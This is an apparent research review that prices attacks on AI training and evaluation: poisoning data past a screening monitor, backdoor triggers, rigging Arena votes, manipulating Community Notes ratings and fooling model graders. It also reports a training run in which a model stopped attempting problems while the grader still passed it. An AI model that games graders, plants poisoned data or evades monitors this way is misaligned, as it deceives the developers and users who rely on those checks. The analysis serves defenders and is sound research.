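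Developers also screen training data for suspicious content, so an attacker may have to pay for failed attempts. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model try to produce training data that would get past a monitor closely related to Anthropic's production monitors and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practice against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately favored the attacker, and the monitor is only one of several defenses at Anthropic.

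The expected cost of getting past a screen is the cost of each attempt divided by the probability that it produces data that passes the screen and still corrupts the model. This formula is not from their work. If each attempt costs $5 and one in 200 works, the attacker needs 200 attempts on average, at an expected cost of $1,000. An attacker who finds a successful pattern may be able to reuse it, so the search is partly a fixed cost, but the attacker also pays for each bad item.

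Without a copy of the monitor, the attacker has to submit real data and risks losing an account or a job with each failure. If a failure costs b dollars, the expected total becomes

a/p + b(1 − p)/p.

With b at $100, the $1,000 search costs about $20,900. Lowd and Meek's results on spam filters suggested that secrecy adds little protection when the attacker can test messages freely. Secrecy can add a lot when every failed test is expensive, so developers who penalize failed tests gain more from keeping the monitor private.

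Screening does not raise the attacker's cost when the bad items look harmless. Clarke's number lists would pass any check for German text, because the backdoor comes from the pattern across the whole dataset.

### Separate prices for broad damage and hidden triggers

The experiments support different curves for different goals. The table shows how adding honest data affects the number of bad items an attacker needs.

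| Goal | Data | Effect of more honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish or German after a trigger | Pretraining text or example answers | Almost none (Souly and colleagues) |
| A false claim in multiple-choice answers | Upvotes | Little, up to 100 clean examples per bad one (Hillel and colleagues) |
| German after a trigger, learned from number lists | Example answers | Can make the attack work, above a minimum dose (Clarke and colleagues) |
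| A brand name after a trigger | Preference pairs | Untested, because the dataset size stayed fixed (*PoisonBench*) |
| Longer answers to every prompt | Label flips | Probably raises it in proportion |

The last entry rests mainly on theory. If an attacker wants to change how a model answers everyone, honest labels contradict the false ones on the same kinds of prompts, as they do on a leaderboard. An earlier study that Clarke and colleagues cite provides some experimental support. In that study, hidden traits passed from one model to another through unrelated data, without a trigger, but the transfer almost stopped when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model. None of the studies in this group measured a broad change in behavior at several dataset sizes.

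The two kinds of attack therefore need different price formulas. A broad change that requires a share s of N labels, at c dollars each, costs about csN. A hidden trigger that requires K bad items costs about cK, plus the cost of passing any screen. The answer-lengthening attack flipped 8,040 labels, or 5%, of one dataset. At $2.10 each, those flips would cost about $17,000, or about $170,000 in a dataset ten times as large if the share needed stayed the same. If 100 bad items were enough for a trigger, they would cost $210 in either dataset. However, Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold suggests that some triggers planted through RLHF need thousands of labels.

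A trigger usually does less damage than a broad change, because it works only when somebody includes it in a prompt. The exception is a trigger that honest users supply without knowing it. *PoisonBench* included a test in which every training prompt stated the current year. The researchers corrupted only the prompts dated 2024 or 2025, which made up 3% of the data, and left those dated 2022 or 2023 clean. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the corrupted ones. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, though neither year had appeared in the training data. If a product automatically adds the date to every prompt, a trigger like this would affect all its users after a certain day, and the attacker would do broad damage with only as much corrupted data as a trigger needs.

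## What does it cost in dollars to move a leaderboard or a crowd rating?

A corrupt label from a hired labeler can be priced from the labeler's wage. Visitors to public sites vote for free, so the price of a false vote depends on what an attacker has to buy to cast it: accounts, working time, and a way to tell which model wrote which answer. Two research teams have estimated these costs. One estimated that an attacker could move a model from second to first place on Arena for $440 if the site had no defenses. The other estimated that ten ratings, which are enough to push some fact-checks on the social network X past its main scoring threshold, cost $30.50. Both estimates are incomplete, and a single rule can multiply either of them by 100 or more.

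### Recognizing an anonymous model

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so an attacker who wants to help one model first has to recognize its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested two ways to do this. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who studied dropped votes.) The simpler way is to ask the model "Who are you?" Seven well-known models gave an answer containing their own name or their developer's more than 90% of the time. Arena already discarded votes in which an answer named the model, so this method was of little use there.

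The second method uses logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers. For each prompt, the researchers collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from other models, counted the words in each, and fitted the classifier to those counts. It was right 92% to 96% of the time on ordinary English prompts. It was more accurate on prompts about math or code and on prompts in languages such as Chinese and Spanish. With the best of these prompts, accuracy was above 95% for most models.

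The attacker pays about $0.13 for fifty sample answers of 512 tokens (short pieces of text) each from a proprietary model, and $0.05 for fifty from an open one, at the highest prices the researchers paid. Sampling ten proprietary and twenty open models costs $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts. An attacker who can reuse one good prompt indefinitely needs only that prompt, so most of the $440 pays for finding it.

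A developer promoting its own model, the attacker with the most obvious motive, can skip this expense. It can recognize its model's answers by logging everything the model writes and looking up each Arena answer in the log, or by training the model to respond to certain prompts in a way that only the developer would notice.

### 696 votes and 45,000 battles

Huang and colleagues wrote the total cost as

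cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × (price per account) + N × (price per action) + (cost of recognizing the models).

N is the number of actions the attack takes, m is the number one account can perform before the site stops it, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts.

To estimate N, they simulated attacks on 1,670,250 real Arena votes from 477,322 users. The attacker submits a prompt, checks whether the target model wrote either answer, votes for the target if so, and otherwise leaves without voting. Each prompt submitted counts as one *interaction*, with or without a vote. The classifier used for the check is wrong 5% of the time. They recalculated the Bradley–Terry scores and the ranking after every 1,000 prompts.

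| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |

The model moving up from second place was an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each useful vote took about 65 interactions because Arena picks the models. If all 129 models are equally likely to be picked, a particular one appears in 2 of every 129 battles, or about one in 65.

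The 696 votes don't seem to include votes the attacker casts by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the battles without the target, the attacker also votes in about 2,200 of those. These extra votes hardly affect the attack. When the researchers had the attacker vote at random instead of abstaining, the number of interactions needed stayed about the same. But the site would receive about 2,900 votes from this attacker, which gives it more data for detecting the attack.

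### How each defense changes the bill

With no defenses, an attacker needs only one account and can use a program to submit the prompts for almost nothing, so nearly all of the cost is the $440 for recognizing the models. Arena has always had some defenses, including bot detection, so $440 is a baseline and not an estimate for the real site.

Defenses raise the other two terms by amounts that depend on prices Huang and colleagues mostly leave open. *Gaming Consensus*, the study of fact-checks on X (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), provides two of these prices. A phone-verified account costs $3 a month, the price of a cheap prepaid plan, and a rating done by hand costs about $0.05, or ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. The table applies these prices to the 45,000 interactions, plus an assumed one cent to have a paid service solve each CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots.

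| Defense | Largest cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | Recognizing the models, $440 | $440 |
| A CAPTCHA for each interaction | CAPTCHAs, $450 | $890 |
| Phone-verified accounts, 100 interactions each | 450 accounts, $1,350 | $1,790 |
| Bot detection that forces work by hand | Labor, $2,250 | $2,690 |
| Phone-verified accounts, 10 interactions each | 4,500 accounts, $13,500 | $13,940 |
| A new prompt for each interaction | Recognizing the models, $99,000 | $99,000 |

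In the last row, the site ignores or discounts votes on previously used prompts, as Huang and colleagues suggest. The attacker then needs a new prompt and a new classifier for every action. Each pair costs $2.20, so 45,000 pairs cost $99,000. Moving the fifth-placed model to first would cost about $453,000.

The $99,000 figure depends on how the site applies the rule. If a prompt counts as used only after someone votes on it, the attacker can keep submitting the same prompt until the target appears. The attacker would then need one prompt per vote, or about 2,900 including mistaken votes, at a cost of $6,400. The cost reaches $99,000 only if the site counts a prompt as used even when the visitor leaves without voting.

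Rate limits have a similar weakness. The cost formula treats m as a limit for the whole attack, but rate limits usually reset. If an account can submit 100 prompts a day, 45,000 prompts take 450 account-days. An attacker who wants to finish in one day needs 450 accounts, while one who spreads the attack over 30 days needs only 15, which cost $45 at the phone-plan price. A daily limit mainly slows the attacker down, and honest votes keep arriving in the meantime.

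### What honest users pay

Most honest visitors already have an email address or a phone number, so a login requirement costs them no money. They do lose their anonymity, and Huang and colleagues warn that this may change how people use the site. A strict rate limit shuts out the most active voters. The researchers suggest basing the limit on honest users' normal activity, for example the median, but about half of honest users exceed the median.

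CAPTCHAs look like a poor trade-off. If each one takes ten seconds, requiring one for every vote would have taken the voters in this dataset about 4,600 hours in total and added only about $29 to the cost of the attack. Requiring one for every interaction would add $450, but honest visitors would then have to solve a CAPTCHA for every prompt. The unique-prompt rule takes no extra time, but it discards honest votes from people who ask a common question or try a popular riddle.

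Arena can also look for suspicious voters. Huang and colleagues designed a test that compares a user's choices with those of ordinary users and flags anyone whose record would be very unlikely for an honest voter. At the 1% significance level they used, it would also flag about 1% of honest users, or roughly 4,800 people in the dataset. The test detected attackers who voted at random in battles without their target model, but not those who followed the public leaderboard in those battles.

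To catch this second group, the researchers proposed adding a little noise to the published leaderboard. Attackers who copy it reproduce its errors and can be identified that way. More noise makes detection easier, but it also distorts the ranking that people visit the leaderboard to see.

### Voting in every battle

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes 64 of every 65 battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a vote in almost any battle can help the target, because a model's Bradley–Terry score depends on the strength of its opponents. If the target has a good record against model A, a vote that raises A's score makes that record count for more and so raises the target's score too. A vote against the model ranked just above the target also helps. (This is a different team from the Min and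 colleagues who used influence functions on reward models.)

The attacker recognizes both models in each battle and has four options: a win for either side, a tie, or no vote. The attacker calculates how each option would change the gap between the target and the model one place above it, then picks the one that helps the target most. One version of the attack requires Arena's past votes, while another requires only the public scores.

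The table shows the average number of places gained in simulations where the attacker knew the models' names. A "vote" here is what Huang and colleagues call an interaction, because this attacker may choose not to vote.

| Battles | Voting only for the target | Voting in any battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

A gain of five places takes 5,000 votes instead of 20,000, or about 1,000 votes per place. That fits Min and colleagues' summary that only hundreds of votes are needed to improve a ranking, but only for models in the middle of the table, where scores are close together. The average starting rank was 92nd. The method did much less near the top, where the models ranked third to fifth gained one place or none.

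This lowers the first estimate by reducing N. If the fourfold saving applied to the move from second to first, 45,000 interactions would become about 11,000, and the cost would fall from $99,000 to about $25,000. The results for top models suggest that the actual saving is smaller. The new attack also leaves more evidence because it casts more votes. In 20,000 battles, an attacker who votes only for the target casts about 310 useful votes, while the new method can take up to 5,000 votes to gain the same five places. The new method is therefore relatively cheaper on a site that limits prompts and relatively more expensive on one that limits or inspects votes.

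Min and colleagues' classifier lowers the $99,000 figure more than their saving in battles does. Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each prompt. Min and colleagues trained one language model to recognize 25 models from their answers to 4,000 prompts, and it still identified the right model 79% of the time on new prompts. To use new prompts, the attacker therefore needs only more questions like those in the training data, which came from Reddit and Quora. At the highest price Huang and colleagues paid, 4,000 answers from each of 129 models would cost at most about $1,300, plus some computing time. Accuracy would probably be lower with so many models, but the attack tolerates errors. When half of the battles involved models that the attacker couldn't identify, the better version of the attack still gained six places from 20,000 battles.

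Min and colleagues also tested a filter that discards surprising votes. If the past scores give one model more than a 70% chance of winning and it loses, the site ignores the vote. The attack still gained six or seven places from 20,000 battles, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter also discards honest votes. When the favorite has a 75% chance of winning, the filter removes the quarter of honest votes that went the other way, so the favorite appears to win every time. If the site applied the filter to all new votes, the gaps between models' scores would grow until the scores no longer measured what voters prefer.

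### What Arena asks of voters now

People can use Arena without logging in, at lower rate limits, but they need an account to compare images or videos. Creating an account requires a Google login or an email address, and Arena rejects temporary addresses. If Arena counts votes on text comparisons from visitors who haven't logged in, the account term in the formula is small, and the attacker's main expense is getting past rate limits and bot detection.

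Arena's rate limits apply both to each model and to chats overall, according to its help page, but Arena doesn't publish the figures. Arena's *FAQ* invites people to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. In an experiment Arena described in August 2026, each user gets a daily allowance of credits, but text and code battles don't use it up. This makes sense for a site that needs votes, but it leaves m, the number of actions per account, high for the actions that affect the ranking.

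Two other features of Arena help an attacker. Arena reveals both models' names after each vote (*How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026), so every vote also gives the attacker two labeled answers for training a classifier, even for models that aren't available anywhere else. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also allows the site to pick new and leading models more often than others. If a model appears twice as often, the attacker needs about half as many interactions to cast the same number of votes for it.

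Arena now has about three times as many votes as the simulation used, but that total is a poor guide to how many votes the newest models have, and those models often compete for first place. In the simulation, the top two models had 14,514 and 20,071 votes, while the third- and fifth-placed models had 77,509 and 47,703.

Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024 and then worked with its team, several of whom became co-authors. When the paper appeared in January 2025, Arena's team said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that there had been none, since the researchers' test missed attackers who copied the public ranking.

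### Moving up without a false vote

A developer can gain places on a leaderboard even if every voter is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of more than 2 million Arena comparisons, argued that opaque processes gave large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta an unfair advantage. The Decoder reported that Arena, then called LMArena, disputed the claims. One practice at issue is selective submission, in which a company tests several unreleased versions of a model and publishes only the best-scoring one.

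Testing several versions of a model and picking the top scorer helps a company partly through luck. After 2,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a model's score has a standard error of about 7.8 Elo points. If a company tests ten equally good versions, the top scorer will be rated about 12 points too high on average. An attacker would need to add about 70 false votes to one version's 2,000 to get the same boost. The company pays to make the versions, but it buys no accounts and breaks no rules, because Arena's policy explicitly allows providers to test several versions. Arena also shares the results with them privately.

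LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. The arithmetic supports this for the part of the bias due to luck, since a 12-point boost shrinks to about 2.4 points after 8,000 more votes. Arena now also marks such a score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release.

New votes don't correct a rating earned by a version that voters prefer but the public can't use, and the cost per false vote doesn't measure this problem because the votes are genuine. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on Arena. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had customized this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. In response, Arena added the publicly available version and tightened its policy.

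### A rating that requires agreement

The second cost estimate is for Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. Users write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). These crowd ratings don't train or rank AI models, but the system has a defense that Arena lacks. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a large number of votes is not enough. Selvam and colleagues call this a *bridging* system.

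The system predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, and iᵤ measures how generously the user rates. The user's position fᵤ and the note's position fₙ are numbers on a single scale, which in practice mostly reflects political leaning. Their product is large when a note appeals to the user's side. The note's *bridging score*, iₙ, is the part of the rating that these other terms don't explain, and X requires it to exceed about 0.40.

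For a single note, this amounts to drawing a line through a graph. Each rating is a point, with the rater's position on the horizontal axis and the rating, minus μ and iᵤ, on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note's partisan appeal, and its height at position zero is the bridging score. Suppose μ and iᵤ are both 0.17, the averages that Selvam and colleagues use. If raters at 0.5 all choose "helpful" and an equal number at −0.5 all choose "not helpful", the line passes through zero at a height of 0.16, and the note fails. If both groups choose "helpful", the height is 0.66, and it passes. (The real system also pulls all the scores toward zero, which lowers both figures a little.)

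An attacker therefore needs accounts that seem to disagree. The system estimates a user's position from past ratings, so the attacker can create a position by rating old notes the way a person who held it would. X publishes its code and, after a 48-hour delay, its ratings data. Selvam and colleagues used both to train a small model that predicts a note's position and score from its text. They simulated 100 false accounts, each rating 100 notes, and aimed to spread the accounts' positions evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The resulting positions ranged from about −0.4 to 0.4. The attacker then has all the accounts rate a chosen note as helpful, which the system counts as agreement across the political divide.

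### The Manipulation Resistance Score

Selvam and colleagues define a note's *Manipulation Resistance Score* as the smallest number of extra ratings that would lift it over the threshold, analogous to the minimum number of flips for a reward model. To estimate it, they find the position and rating that raise the note's score most, add that rating, recalculate, and repeat until the note passes. A different combination might take fewer ratings, so the estimate is an upper limit on the true minimum for the core algorithm.

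This analysis used recent notes from X's January 2025 data. The table shows the share of notes that would pass with fewer than ten extra ratings, for different limits on how extreme the false accounts' positions can be.

| Notes with a starting score | Positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Positions from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
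| Below 0.40 (all that fail) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline result, 10.7% for notes in the lower half, assumes that the attacker can use positions anywhere from −1 to 1. The simulated accounts reached only part of that range, though some real users hold positions in the rest of it. Within the part they reached, the figure is 7.0%. Very unpopular notes were safe in either case, and most of the vulnerable notes were already fairly close to passing.

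The calculation also showed that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note sits near −0.5 and found it helpful. A new rater at −1 who marks it "not helpful" pulls down the far left end of the line, so the line slopes steeply upward and its height at zero rises. A defender who looks only for bursts of "helpful" ratings would miss this, though Selvam and colleagues expect it to be the attacker's best choice only in rare cases.

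### Ten ratings for $30.50

Their cost formula has the same form as the one for Arena:

cost = (training the prediction model) + nᵥ × nₐ × (price per account) + nᵥ × (price per rating).

Here nᵥ is the number of ratings the attack needs and nₐ is the number of accounts needed per rating. The prediction model costs almost nothing, because processing the text of every note costs under $20 and one provider's free allowance covers it. Ten ratings from ten accounts cost 10 × $3 for the phone plans and 10 × $0.05 for the work, or $30.50 in total, and the accounts make up 98% of that. On an undefended Arena, by contrast, one account is enough and the main cost is recognizing the models.

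The estimate leaves out two expenses. X requires accounts to be at least six months old before they can rate notes, and each account needs a rating history. If the attacker has to keep ten phone plans running for six months, the plans cost $180. If each account also rates 100 old notes by hand, as in the simulation, that adds about $50 and brings the cost of the first note to about $230. An attacker who buys old accounts or automates the ratings might pay less.

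Later notes are much cheaper, since the same accounts can rate them for another $0.50 per note plus the monthly phone bill. If an attacker pushed 100 notes over the threshold within a month of setting up, the average cost would be about $2.80 per note. A price per note is therefore of little use without the number of notes the attacker can manipulate before X catches the accounts.

The $30.50 figure excludes several of X's safeguards against reuse because the study analyzes only the core scoring algorithm. One safeguard looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, and it can discard their ratings. Another recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. A third requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale, which barely slows this attack because its accounts already come from both sides. Once X shows a note, many more people see and rate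 it, so a bad one can lose its status. That may not matter to an attacker who only needs a false note to stay up for a few hours.

Some of the omitted factors would lower the cost. An attacker could use a better combination of ratings, and could also give accounts a history of harsh ratings so that a "helpful" from them counts for more. Selvam and colleagues mention both possibilities but don't measure how much they would save.

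Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern there. They had a reason to present the system as well defended, and readers have to rely partly on their account of how well the extra safeguards work. But they also published a weakness in their employer's product, and anyone can rerun the main analysis on X's public data and code. Every experiment was a simulation, so the results don't show that anyone has manipulated a note on the live site this way.

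### Choosing raters at random

Most of the fixes they considered would also hurt honest users. Stricter identity checks would exclude some contributors, CAPTCHAs would slow down rating, and a higher threshold would delay or block good notes while the misleading posts spread. They preferred to draw raters at random, which would raise nₐ, the number of accounts per rating.

If only a random 1% of accounts can affect a particular note, an attacker needs 100 accounts, on average, for each one that gets picked. Ten effective ratings then take 1,000 accounts instead of ten, which raises the cost of phone plans from $30 to $3,000. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker has only about an even chance of getting at least ten picked, because the number picked varies. A 95% chance takes about 1,570 accounts, which cost roughly $4,700. Honest users pay nothing extra, but only 1% of them can affect any one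 note.

The version X adopted lets everyone keep rating. X already asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. It now calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone, and if the two scores differ too much, it doesn't show the note. An attacker can flood a note with ratings but can't choose which accounts X will ask. How much this raises the cost of an attack depends on how many people X asks and how large a difference it tolerates, so the factor of 100 is only an illustration.

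Arena also assigns models at random, so visitors can't choose which ones they compare. This multiplies the number of interactions per vote by 65, not far from 100, but adds much less to the cost. An attacker who gets the wrong pair can submit another prompt for a few cents or less. On X, an account that isn't picked for a note can't try again, so another chance costs another $3.

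## What does it cost to fool a model that grades?

A model grader tends to give the same verdict to the same kind of input, so an attacker who finds an answer that it overrates can keep submitting that answer, whereas an attacker on a crowd site pays again for every new account or rating. Most of the cost of fooling a model grader is in finding the weakness. Adding graders raises the cost by less than one might expect, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. A model in training can also find a weakness without any attacker.

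### Paying once

If finding a weakness costs F and using it once costs u, then n corrupted verdicts cost

F + un.

With a crowd, F is small and u is close to a wage. With a model grader, u is close to zero.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested three benchmarks graded by GPT-4 by submitting "null models", which return the same text whatever the question. One benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's answers. Texts that argued for a high score won less than 1% of these comparisons. A handwritten text designed to confuse the grader about what it was comparing won 76.8%, after the benchmark's correction for length. An automated search for a better version raised this to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. Null models also matched the top model on Arena-Hard-Auto and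 beat the top score on MT-bench.

The search ran for 384 rounds on ten public instructions, without access to the benchmark's instructions. If each round graded each instruction once, that is 3,840 gradings. At $0.06 each, the earlier estimate for a GPT-4 comparison, the search would cost about $230. The table compares this with bribing human judges at $0.67 per verdict, the estimated price of an honest comparison, and assumes that each use of the finished text costs $0.001.

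| Corrupted verdicts | Model grader | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $230 | $67 |
| 805 | $231 | $539 |
| 10,000 | $240 | $6,700 |

The model grader becomes the cheaper target after about 340 verdicts. That figure leaves out the attacker's own time, which may be the larger part of the fixed cost F. A week's work at $50 an hour would add $2,000 and move the break-even point to about 3,300 verdicts.

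F also depends on the grader. The handwritten text won less than 3% of comparisons when Zheng and colleagues used two Llama 3 models as graders. A search raised that to about 95%. It used 17 times as many gradings, but anyone can run these models on their own hardware, so the extra gradings require only computing time.

Keeping the grader's instructions secret added little protection. When the search used only reworded versions of those instructions, the resulting text still had a 92.1% win rate when the smaller Llama model graded it using the real ones. A filter for unnatural-looking text also missed the handwritten version.

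### Weaknesses that carry over

An attacker doesn't need access to the grader if an attack developed on one model also works on another. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina (2024) found that short phrases learned on one model could make other graders give any text the maximum score. Graders that scored a single answer were much easier to fool than graders that compared two.

Later results vary by grader. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports attack success rates above 70% against Google's open Gemma models and between 25% and 46% against the now-old GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Between open models, attacks transferred 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) covers ten graders and 15 kinds of attack and finds no model family that resists all 15. When attacks transfer, an attacker can search for one on a free model, avoiding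 fees and the risk of being noticed.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness by accident while training a model on reasoning problems, using Qwen2.5-72B to check each answer against a reference solution. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and no longer attempted the problems, but the grader kept marking them correct. The team then tried ten near-empty answers on a range of graders and five sets of questions. The table shows how often the graders accepted them.

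| Grader | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade and patched | 0.1% | 2.9% |

### What a patch does to the cost

The patch in the last row added 20,000 training examples, each an opening sentence with no solution, labeled "incorrect". None of the ten test answers was among them. The patched grader agreed with human judges about as well as the unpatched one, so the patch did not make it too strict. Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 grading examples, which had already cut the average error from 12.6% to 1.1%.

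A patch makes the attacker's old text worthless, so the attacker has to pay F again. If the operator fixes each weakness after m uses, the average cost per use is

F/m + u.

With F at $230, that is about 29 cents if the operator patches the grader after 805 uses and $2.30 if the operator patches it after 100. An operator who patches quickly enough can therefore make a model grader more expensive to corrupt than a human judge. But the next weakness may cost less to find than the first. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases similar to ones that already worked and found new ones that fooled GPT-4o. They didn't report what it would cost to find a new weakness in the patched grader.

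One defense that needs no training is to remove the question from the grader's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference solution. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's error on grade-school math from 87.6% to zero. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to graders that solve the question instead of assessing the answer. The fix is harder to apply outside math because graders there often need the question to judge the answer.

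Asking the same grader several times is less reliable. Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over five attempts cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Do several graders multiply the cost?

Suppose one candidate text in ten fools a given grader. An attacker expects to try ten candidates to fool one grader, and 100 to fool two whose errors are independent. If the errors have correlation ρ and each grader falls for a share p of the candidates, the second grader multiplies the number of attempts by

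1 / (p + ρ(1 − p)).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ρ by giving graders pairs of answers with known correct choices. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families on a language-understanding test. The table applies the formula to these correlations, with p at 10%.

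| Pair of graders | ρ | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 |
| A leading commercial model and a small open one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 6.1 |
| Average pair among nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Average pair among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.7 |

Neither study makes this calculation, and the correlations describe mistakes on ordinary answers, not on answers built to deceive. The transfer rates support the same conclusion. If 50.5% to 62.6% of successful attacks also work on a second open model, having to fool both models multiplies the cost by only 1.6 to 2.0.

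Larger panels don't solve the problem. The variance of an average of k equally correlated verdicts is the same as for

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli's nine graders were worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of further graders with the same average correlation could raise this above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader and about 94% expected from independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data, found that 21 grader set-ups were worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the family helps more than changing the prompt.

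A strong grader may work best alongside a weaker one. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six commercial ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. An operator worried about attacks might accept the lower accuracy, particularly if an answer has to satisfy both kinds of grader to pass.

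### Favoritism that costs nothing

A developer can also get a higher grade without finding a weakness in the grader, if the grader is related to the developer's model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank all eight answers to each, with the names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight models did this, including those that wrote the weakest answers. Better writing can't explain the difference, because it compares rankings of the same answer.

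Graders also favor models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models and found that graders gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than other graders gave it. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in a top-ten list from AlpacaEval. The effect was smallest for Llama, at 3.4 points. *Play Favorites* (2025) found favoritism among GPT and Claude graders but none for Llama or Mistral, so the size of the bias seems to depend on the test.

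This may be partly because graders give higher scores to text they can easily predict. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. A developer who chooses the grader for a benchmark can get the advantage without spending anything. On a panel, the advantage goes to whichever family supplies the most graders.

### When optimization does the spending

The accident in Zhao's training run is an example of *reward over-optimization*, in which training keeps raising the grader's score after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. Researchers usually measure the amount of optimization by how far the model has moved from its starting point, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, K. K is the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, averaged over the answers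 the trained model writes. If every answer the model now writes is ten times as likely as it was before training, K is about 2.3.

A developer can also increase K without training the model. In *best-of-n sampling*, the developer generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This increases K by about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for 16 answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, established the basic curve. Measuring real quality with people would have been slow and expensive, so they let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. It labeled the data for other reward models, and they then optimized against those. The gold score first rose in proportion to √K and later declined. With d for √K, the gain follows

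R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at ln d = α/β − 1. The whole gain is gone when ln d = α/β, which is e times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times its K. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits DPO and similar methods, although a quadratic in d fits about as well.

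Honest labels move the peak outward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their theory, a gain can't exceed what the distance K allows, and it also can't exceed the expected quality of the best answer that M comparisons could identify. The best of many random draws improves only with the logarithm of their number. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

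Developers should therefore let K grow only as fast as ln M. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises ln M from 9.2 to 11.5, which adds only 2.3 to the distance the model in training can safely move. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the largest achievable gain grows by about 12%. At $2.10 per label, the larger set costs $210,000 instead of $21,000. Extra data protects a leaderboard much more, because ten times as many honest votes make a real lead ten times as hard to erase.

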